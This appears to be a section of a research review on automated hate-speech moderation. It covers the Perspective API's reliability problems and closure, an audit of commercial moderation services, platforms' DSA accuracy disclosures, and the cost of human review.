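On HateDay, Perspective beat the open hate speech models in every language except German, although its developers built it to detect toxicity. It also scored comments for severe toxicity, insults, profanity, threats and attacks on identity. According to Discourse, which makes forum software with a Perspective plug-in, people created the training data by rating internet comments on a scale from very toxic to very healthy. The service eventually covered 18 languages and had 38 million training records.

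Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. If a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity in that dataset, the same score would mean only a 17% chance on a forum where 5% of comments are toxic.

Researchers relied on Perspective because it was free, fast and easy to use, and because Jigsaw documented it better than most companies document their services. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used it to help evaluate their models' output and remove harmful training data. Once well-known benchmarks included Perspective scores, new studies had to use it to get comparable results.

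Hartmann and colleagues argue that this dependence had several costs:

- **Results changed without warning.** Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users a way to keep the old version. When other researchers rescored a popular set of test prompts, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark.
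- **Errors could confirm themselves.** Some researchers trained classifiers on Perspective's scores and then used Perspective to evaluate them. A classifier that copied its mistakes would do well on such a test.
- **Researchers used it for things it wasn't built to measure.** On tweets by members of the US Congress, its best F1 for detecting political incivility was 0.33 at any threshold.
- **Nobody outside could explain its biases.** It gave one abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Jigsaw didn't publish enough about the annotators or their work for outsiders to find the cause.

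Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it. No comparable evidence exists about its closed competitors, so the criticism doesn't show that Perspective was worse than they are.

Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. It offers no direct help with moving to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so researchers can compare a successor with Perspective. The archive can't score new texts, so a study that follows a community beyond 2026 will need a different tool for the later years.

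None of the obvious replacements solves all of these problems. Detoxify is open, but it was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers only seven languages. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the underlying model without changing its name, which could again make results hard to compare.

### An audit of five commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested Perspective and four other moderation services with more than five million queries in 2024. Half the texts in each dataset were hateful. The table shows the results on Civil Comments, which is mostly explicit reader comments, and on the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which has more implied hate and stereotypes. The last column applies the error rates from Civil Comments to traffic that is 0.7% hateful.

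| Service | Civil Comments, false alarms | Civil Comments, misses | SBIC, false alarms | SBIC, misses | Precision at 0.7% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% | 8% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% | 1% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% | 2% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% | 3% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% | 14% |

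Amazon's service was the most accurate on Civil Comments, at 92% against 88% for Perspective. On ordinary traffic, though, Perspective's flags would be right almost twice as often, because it raises fewer than half as many false alarms. A balanced test can therefore point a platform to the wrong service. (Civil Comments comes from Perspective's own developers, which probably gave it an advantage, and the audit kept only comments on which all annotators had agreed.)

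Every service missed a larger share of the hateful texts in SBIC than in Civil Comments. To find out why the services made mistakes, the auditors estimated how much each word contributed to a score. Positive words such as "lucky" and "brave" lowered the scores of some hateful texts, the same problem that a friendly tone causes in detecting benevolent sexism. The auditors also read a sample of the missed texts and found that 19% to 28% were implicit hate, depending on the service.

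The audited services moderated texts about women more accurately than texts about the other seven groups. On machine-written implicit hate, their AUC for texts about women ranged from 0.71 for Microsoft to 0.90 for Perspective. But the audit does not report results for benevolent sexism separately, so high scores on texts about women may come mostly from posts that are easier to classify.

Some of the errors came from the choice of threshold. Perspective missed 75% of the hateful machine-written texts, but its AUC on them was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that companies give customers better advice on choosing a threshold. They also note that Jigsaw discouraged customers from removing comments without human oversight.

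### What platforms disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. Since July 2025, the official templates have included accuracy, precision and recall. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first reports in the new format, which cover the second half of 2025. The figures combine all kinds of prohibited content, so they don't measure how well the platforms detect hate speech or sexism.

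The last column of the table is calculated from the other three and shows what share of the items must have broken the rules for those three figures to be consistent.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| YouTube | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1% |
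| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 74% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |

LinkedIn's recall, precision and accuracy imply that about 7% of the items its systems assessed broke the rules. With a recall of 0.87, the systems miss 13 of every 100 violating items. With a precision of 0.98, they also flag about 2 harmless items for every 87 violating ones they catch, which makes about 15 errors. An accuracy of 0.99 means that errors are 1% of all items, so 15 errors correspond to about 1,500 items, of which 100 broke the rules.

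The implied shares differ so much that the platforms can't all have measured the same thing. TikTok's figures fit a set of items that almost all broke the rules, such as posts its systems had already flagged, so they are weak evidence about ordinary traffic. No mix of items is consistent with Snapchat's figures. A platform could also produce odd combinations by averaging each figure separately over languages or countries. The table therefore doesn't show that TikTok detects violations better than Facebook.

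YouTube's systems caught only about 15 of every 10,000 violating items, so their 98.9% accuracy is about what a system that flagged nothing would have scored. For advertisements, YouTube reported catching 9,996 of every 10,000 violating items (a recall of 0.9996).

The reports are also unclear about how much moderation is automated. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automation but marked none of the decisions they sent to the EU's public database as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions as not automated, even though it made them almost instantly. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated.

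#### Why recall is hard to report

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a purely theoretical paper whose authors work at Meta, explains how platforms usually produce such figures. To estimate precision, experts recheck a random sample of removals, which is fairly cheap. To estimate recall, someone has to find violations among the posts the platform left up. If 0.7% of posts break a rule, a random sample needs about 71,000 posts to include 500 violations.

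The law doesn't define accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform could define it as the share of removals that it did not reverse after a complaint. The platform could then raise that share by granting fewer complaints, without correcting any wrong removals.

They suggest using complaints to check the published figures. If a platform removes a million posts and later admits that 47,000 of those removals were wrong, its precision can't be above 95.3%. If user reports then lead it to remove another 140,000 posts that its systems had missed, its recall can't be above 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%. Both limits hold even if very few users complain or report posts, as long as the platform's records are right. The limits can show that a published figure is too high, but not that it is correct, because most users may not have complained.

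### Automatic removal or human review

At a prevalence of 0.7%, the classifier in the first table would flag 55,250 of a million posts. If the platform deleted the flagged posts automatically, it would remove 5,600 abusive posts and 49,650 harmless ones. If moderators checked the flagged posts first, most of the harmless ones would stay up. At 100 posts an hour, reading each flagged post once would take about 550 hours, or 69 eight-hour shifts.

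Review would take more work with the public models tested on HateDay. To catch more than 80% of the hate, moderators would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English alone. In Turkish, reading 10% would catch only about 40%. Reading just 1% of tweets would catch 20–40% of the hate in most places.

A platform can reduce the work by starting with the posts that the most people will see. In the 2026 study, Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system that ranks tweets by their hate score and by their likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. In the simulation, three moderators read each tweet, at 100 tweets an hour. The target was to prevent 80% of users' engagement with hateful tweets, rather than to find 80% of those tweets.

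For English, the estimated cost was about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue, or $66 million. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, that would pay for about 1,100 moderators, who could check roughly 300,000 tweets a day, or 0.6% of all English tweets. For all eight languages, the estimated cost was 7.9% of revenue. By comparison, the maximum fine under the UK's Online Safety Act is 10% of a company's global turnover.

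Tonneau and colleagues call these costs an upper bound, since a platform could use fewer than three readers per tweet or a better private model. But the simulation is optimistic in one respect, because it uses engagement in the first ten minutes to decide which tweets to review and then counts that same engagement as prevented. Real moderators would be too late to prevent it. The method could still work if tweets that are popular early also attract most of the later engagement, but the study has no engagement data after the first ten minutes.

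Twitter had far fewer moderators than this plan requires. With the staff it reported in 2023, the simulated system prevented only 24.5% of engagement with hate, averaged over six languages. On the real platform, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months after the sampled day. Scam tweets were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral ones, while for hateful tweets the difference was at most about 3 points. Since Twitter removed other prohibited content much more often, weak detection probably doesn't fully explain why so much hate stayed online, although scams may also be easier to detect.

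Human review mainly corrects false alarms. If a classifier gives "Women are happier when a man handles the money" a low score, moderators won't be sent the post unless a user reports it. A platform can also have moderators read a small random sample of unflagged posts to estimate how much sexism its classifier misses.
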